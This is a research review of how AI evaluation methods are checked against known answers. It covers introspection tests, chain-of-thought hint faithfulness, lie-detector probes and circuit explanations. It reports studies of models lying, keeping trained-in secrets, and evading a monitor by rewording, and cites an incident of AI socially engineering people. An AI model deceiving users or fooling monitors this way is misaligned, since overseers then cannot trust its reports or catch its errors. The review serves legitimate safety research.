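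A success rate can look too high if it is measured on the same concepts used to choose the best settings. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tests models that process both images and text, avoids this by choosing settings on 50 concepts and measuring performance on 100 others. It also shows that strengths are hard to compare because concept vectors vary in length. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, they become about 20 times longer between layers 21 and 41, so the same α adds a far longer vector in the later layer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) therefore measures strength relative to the length of a typical activation. A strength of 4 adds a vector four times that length. A model that notices such a large disturbance may still be unable to report on its ordinary activity, and Lindsey cautions that injection puts models in an unnatural situation.

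### When "yes" does not mean detection

Trials without an injection show how often a model normally answers yes, but not whether the injection makes it more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested for this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with harder controls, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4–54% of coherent responses, and it made no false reports in 30 trials without an injection. But when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, the injected model answered yes 29% of the time at one of the best settings. It answered yes 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into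 a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

At the best settings, the model still answered yes more often to the real question than to the absurd ones, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it did detect something. But a false-alarm rate of zero without injections understates how often an injected model wrongly answers yes. The fairer negative control is to ask an injected model a similar question whose correct answer is no.

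The model was much worse at identifying the concept, naming it correctly in at most 14% of responses at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses. If the model had partly recognised the concepts, its wrong guesses should have resembled them. Some correct answers may also be weak evidence of identification, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is.

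*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks models which of ten positions in a text contains the injection, because a general tendency to say yes can't help with this question. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters all did better than the 10% expected from guessing. They did poorly when the text contained the concept words themselves instead of an injection, so unusual words alone do not explain the result.

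A model that correctly detects injections may still be unable to distinguish a change in its activations from an odd prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one here too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance, and the other model mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues argue that the original results could come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They conclude that the simpler test can't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

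Lindsey found some evidence that models can distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading. When he injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, the model could often name the concept when asked about its thoughts and still copy the sentence correctly. The injection therefore did not simply replace the text, but the task did not require the model to decide whether an unusual state came from the prompt or from a change to its activations.

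### When "no" does not mean the information is missing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. They showed no ability to detect the changes. Across 11,216 pairs of trials with and without a change, their answers gave an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing.

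A null result like this could mean that the test was too weak, so Ferrara included a positive control, a case in which the method should succeed. He tested a model trained to report such changes, and it classified all 200 trials correctly. The information was also present in the ordinary models, since a simple classifier that read their activations detected the changes with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it reported lower confidence after a change.

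Most of the studies with positive results used larger models, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the three models that located injections among ten positions were also small. The form of the question and the kind of change probably matter too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model detected 0.3% of injections with a plain prompt. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model detected 39.9%, while the false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

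Training has a similar effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the version of Gemma-3-27B without assistant training claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The assistant version made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. A detection rate therefore depends on the model, its training, the prompt and the injection, so a low rate is weak evidence that the model contains no usable signal.

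### Hints planted in a prompt

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint. In a typical design, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), they ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer. They then ask it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

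*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports results for a subtler hint. The prompt began with several easy questions that had a black square beside each correct answer, and the final question had a black square beside an answer that might be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the marked answer, it mentioned the square only 3% of the time. Models trained to reason at length mentioned it more often, with rates of 17% for a version of Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek R1 and 35% for a version of Gemini.

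The researchers know the hint's effect because they ask the same question with and without it. They can still be wrong about a single question, since a model may change its answer by chance. Suppose a model that sees the same four-option question twice changes its answer 9% of the time, with the changes spread evenly over the other three options. It will then switch to the hinted option by chance in 3% of questions. If it switches to that option in 15% of questions when the hint is present, about a fifth of those switches happened by chance, and reasoning that didn't mention the hint would be accurate in those cases. Researchers could measure the rate of chance switches by asking each question several times without the hint.

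A newer test, in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserts a fragment into the model's reasoning that tells it to leave out an expected answer, such as Einstein, and gives a plausible or extreme reason. The fragments influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose this. Because the cause is in the written reasoning, the test checks whether the model mentions it when later explaining its answer.

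*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an option more carefully and find a good argument for it. The written argument could then be a cause of the answer, though not a complete explanation of it. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

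*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared whether a model's reasoning acknowledged an authority's suggestion with how strongly the suggestion acted inside the model. The researchers measured that strength by replacing some of the model's activations and recording how far this restored its answer. The correlation was 0.006 across 30 cases, with a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.36. In the nine cases where the answer had changed, the correlation was 0.58, with an interval from about −0.14 to 0.90. With so few cases, the study doesn't settle whether the two measures are related.

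The rest of the reasoning is harder to check because researchers have no matching run in which they know that a particular step had no influence. Suppose the model writes that a patient's fever rules out one diagnosis, then chooses another. The fever may have determined the choice, or the model may have favoured the second diagnosis before writing anything. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an older approach in which researchers cut the reasoning short, add mistakes to it or paraphrase it. If the answer changes, it depended on the written text. But these edits can't reveal a cause that the model never wrote down, and planted hints can reveal only the unwritten causes that researchers thought to plant.

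## AI properties for which no true answer is available

A method's success on planted cases is good evidence about natural ones only if the test meets four requirements. The property must be defined precisely enough to have a true value. The tester must be able to set or calculate that value. The planted cases must resemble natural ones in whatever ways affect the method. The method must respond to the property itself, not to some trace of the planting.

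When an analyst injects a transit into Kepler's pixel data, the depth of the dip has an exact definition, the analyst chooses its value, the noise is real, and the software treats the artificial dip like any other. AI properties usually fall short on at least one of these four points.

It is unclear how to define a language model's features. Tests of sparse autoencoders plant directions as the features to find, but a real model's concepts may not all be directions, and nobody knows how to make the planted directions realistic.

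Future behaviour is easier to define. A model will do a particular thing with some frequency in a given situation, and anyone who can build that situation can measure the frequency. But the most important situations are hard to build. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that nobody has examples of highly capable models with bad goals of their own, so tests of safeguards against them rely on stand-ins. A model may also behave differently in an artificial situation because it recognises the situation as a test.

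### What a model believes

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps people predict its behaviour. On this view, many questions about what a system believes have a true answer, but only a rough one. Someone who has forgotten a keycard may believe that it is at home, with no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

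Researchers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants. They are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, and in a plain conversation the model takes no actions that could contradict its words.

A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop that identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the plain prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a tester who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would be scoring the lie detector against a wrong answer.

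Builders of lie detectors usually choose one context as the standard for what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checks for consistency by asking each question five times. A competition described in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* got its labels in a similar way. Using a standard context makes belief measurable, but it counts a sincere change of belief as a lie.

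Planting a belief is harder than planting a behaviour. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes earlier work in which training gave models false beliefs that behaved much like real knowledge, except that beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world stayed brittle. Testers therefore have to check that the model actually holds the belief. Cooney and colleagues note that this check is a form of lie detection, so testers can use only models whose lies can already be detected in at least some setting.

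### Why a false statement does not establish an intention to deceive

Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system makes systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement is weak evidence of strategic deception because it has many other possible causes. The model may be mistaken, or it may have the correct information but make the false statement by reflex, while playing a role or because it was instructed to.

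A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. One way to find out whether it has this idea is to see if it stops whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. A similar question arises for a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it came to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor. Smith and colleagues think it more likely learned a simple habit of harsher wording, because the training was so narrow, but they say further experiments are needed to tell.

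Role-play is harder to classify. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK. But an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience, and here the user wrote the scenario. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models how realistic such prompts were, most rated them far less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Being asked may have made the model notice that the prompts were artificial, so this doesn't prove that it had noticed while answering them.

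In an early version of another test, the user said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon and demanded a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by an explanation that the error was deliberate, which suggests that it was not an attempt to deceive the user. The model may have been refusing to help while still following the format instruction.

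Instructed and role-played lies might still resemble strategic lies inside the model, and a detector trained on them would then work on strategic lies too. But *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) explains that when honest and deceptive examples differ only in their system prompts (the standing instructions given to the model), a detector can learn any stylistic difference those prompts cause.

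von Klinski and colleagues measured how much the prompt matters. They had three models answer factual questions normally and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther. They then tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Most earlier probes did well when each answer followed its own prompt. When the researchers put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt, one probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

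### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem, and think that most of them are useful but none is enough.

Researchers could try to detect known falsehoods instead of deception. These are easier to produce, but whether a falsehood is "known" still depends on what the model believes, so role-play and shifting beliefs cause the same problems. Researchers could also label responses using the model's written reasoning, which is usually clear when the model writes out a plan to deceive. But they would then label a deceptive response as honest whenever the model didn't write out its plan, and they couldn't tell whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model has put into words.

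Fine-tuning can produce models that lie more often and hide it better, but it trains behaviour, so the tester still has to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues think studying agents at work is more promising, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But natural behaviour has many possible explanations and can be even harder to label. They don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies could also work on strategic ones, but nobody could show this without confirmed examples of strategic deception.

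### How builders of detectors reply

Cooney and colleagues, who build detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute, accept much of this criticism. They distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will help auditors find bad behaviour, from a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes. The weak hope is much easier to test, because the tester only has to show that a planted model misbehaves.

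To test the strong hope, researchers trained 13 models to keep secrets. Some, for example, had learned that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate the user's words into French, these models used feminine forms. On new tasks of this kind, models trained to assume a particular gender did so in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other, so they had learned more than to deny knowing the user's gender.

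Three detectors that had done well on prompted lies did much worse on these models. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the secret belief. The best of the three detectors still scored 0.85 when a prompt rather than training supplied the secret about gender, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

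*Rift* (2026) tries to make the lies more natural by having a model play a bluffing game in which it must invent its own falsehood. A measure of the model's internal activity was higher for every invented lie than for a truthful answer about the same fact. This answers the objection that the researchers had supplied the lie, though only for 24 facts in one model and 11 in another. The researchers still supplied the aim of deceiving, because they prompted the model to make the user believe something false.

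von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on examples in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so that it could not treat obedience as a sign of truth. With true and false answers after the same character's prompt, it scored 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B, while the best earlier probe scored 0.90. This is real progress on detecting known falsehoods, but their definition of a lie does not require any intention to deceive.

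*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) matches probes to different kinds of deception instead of seeking a universal detector. Its best-case result for each dataset comes from running all the probes and reporting the most successful one, but someone monitoring a model without labels can't tell which one that is. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) also tried to make models more honest. Training against deception in general and prompts that encourage honesty worked best, but measuring how well they worked still requires knowing what the models believe.

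Lie detectors may score badly partly because the labels they are tested against are wrong. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with fuller information, about a quarter of them changed. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some responses labelled as lies were reflexes or changes of belief, in which case even a perfect lie detector would have scored badly.

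### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Explanations of how a network computes its answers have a different problem, because many incompatible ones can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit.

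One study found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time on their own. It then found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total, to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistently with their activations. For example, suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if anything above 0.25 counts as "on", but an AND gate if only values above 0.75 count. Both interpretations are consistent with the activations if the later neurons can be interpreted to match.

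The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. They tested whether changing those neurons had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 sets of neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

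A researcher who assumes that only one explanation exists may stop at the first one that passes a test and treat that as proof that it is right. The same assumption can distort tests with planted circuits, because the tester will count it as an error if a method returns a different circuit that works equally well.

In language models, too, different sets of neurons can each be enough to change an answer in the same way. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step riddles. In one, the intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero usually changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each riddle in three small models. In 3 of 10 riddles for one model, 7 of 10 for another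 and 7 of 8 for the third, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation need only predict what a network does and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues recall a dispute over a method that changes a network's activations. Critics objected that the changes might work by activating a normally dormant pathway. The method's defenders answered that the explanation was still useful for predicting and manipulating the network. By that standard, two explanations that predict equally well are equally good.

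Some differences between circuits seem harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of tokens also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the method distinguished them.

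This reply is convincing when the aim is to control a behaviour that can be tested directly. It is weaker for unfamiliar inputs, because two explanations can give the same predictions on every test so far and different ones on the next. It also fails for a claim that a model has no mechanism for deception, if one explanation that passes the tests includes such a mechanism and another doesn't. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats matching effects from changes to the network and to the proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a valid explanation.

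Newer work restores uniqueness by adding assumptions, as researchers do in independent component analysis. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) assume that a few hidden factors carry all the effects of a system's units on one another. Each factor must also have some units that influence no other factor and some that are influenced by no other factor. Under these and some further conditions, they prove that the high-level model is unique apart from simple changes in how it is written. They tested the theory on simulations with a known answer and tried their method on a trained network that does arithmetic, where they could judge the result only by inspecting it.

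A uniqueness proof is only as useful as its assumptions are realistic, so researchers need to state those assumptions. *Position* (2026) argues that they often don't. For instance, researchers who replace activations to find a circuit commonly assume that the components they chose include every causal pathway.

### Which answers could become available

Some of these questions have no answer even in principle unless someone changes the question. If thousands of explanations meet every criterion, no experiment that applies only those criteria can distinguish between them. More data would not help, just as it cannot separate two parameters when the data determine only their product. A stricter definition might leave only one explanation, but someone would have to justify that definition. A finite set of tests also cannot determine what a model will do in every untested situation, though each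 situation people can build has an answer.

Researchers seem to lack confirmed examples of strategic deception in AI systems only because they don't yet know enough to identify them. Smith and colleagues argue that people should in principle be able to identify strategic deception in AI systems, because they can identify it in intelligent animals. Doing so would require a much better understanding of how a model's beliefs persist or change between contexts. Researchers also need to know more about how language models represent concepts before they can create a realistic set of planted features.

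Other tests are limited only by labor, money or computation. Hopkins and colleagues had a person check at most ten examples of each kind of lie, and could have paid for more. Cooney and colleagues want testers to train models specifically to evade detectors, which would take a lot of work but no new theory. Checking every subset of neurons is practical for a group of 12, but the number of subsets doubles with each extra neuron. A group of 18 has 262,144 subsets and a group of 40 has about a trillion, so the test soon becomes impossible in practice.

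### Substitutes for a known answer

When no true answer is available, researchers can still look for errors indirectly, for example with a negative control. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities. This cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The selected neurons therefore carried a general signal rather than information about the cities. The random control ruled out that zeroing any 12 neurons would have the same effect, but it could not distinguish between these two explanations.

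Predicting the effect of a new intervention is a harder test. In the riddle experiment, copying the 12 neurons' activations from an unrelated riddle typically reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 85–92%, although the intervals were wide. It should have had little effect if those neurons held only the intermediate answer, so part of the original effect must have come from disrupting the right answer, not from supplying "Simba". This kind of test can refute an explanation but cannot distinguish between two that make the same predictions, like the two algorithms that passed in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

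Agreement between methods is reassuring if they are likely to fail for different reasons. von Klinski and colleagues found that lie probes with quite different training data shared a weakness. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the probes' ratings of "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes tended to rate wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful than correct answers that didn't, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so a majority vote would usually have favored the wrong answer. The exception had given reversed results on some other tests. AI judges can share errors too. When Hopkins and colleagues used five language models to label possible lies in game-playing tasks, each agreed with the majority at least 95% of the time, but the majority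 agreed with a human annotator on only 6 of 10 examples.

Sometimes the true answer arrives later. OpenAI's usage data provided one for forecasts of AI time horizons, showing slower growth on real work than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. The answers for deception are less complete. Von Klinski and colleagues cite an August 2026 incident report from the AI Security Institute as a case of AI socially engineering real people to advance its objectives. Investigators can check whether a detector would have raised an alarm in such a case. But they can study only the deceptions that somebody noticed, and successful deception leaves a record that looks honest. Confirmed cases can eventually show how many of a detector's alarms were real, but not how many deceptions it missed.
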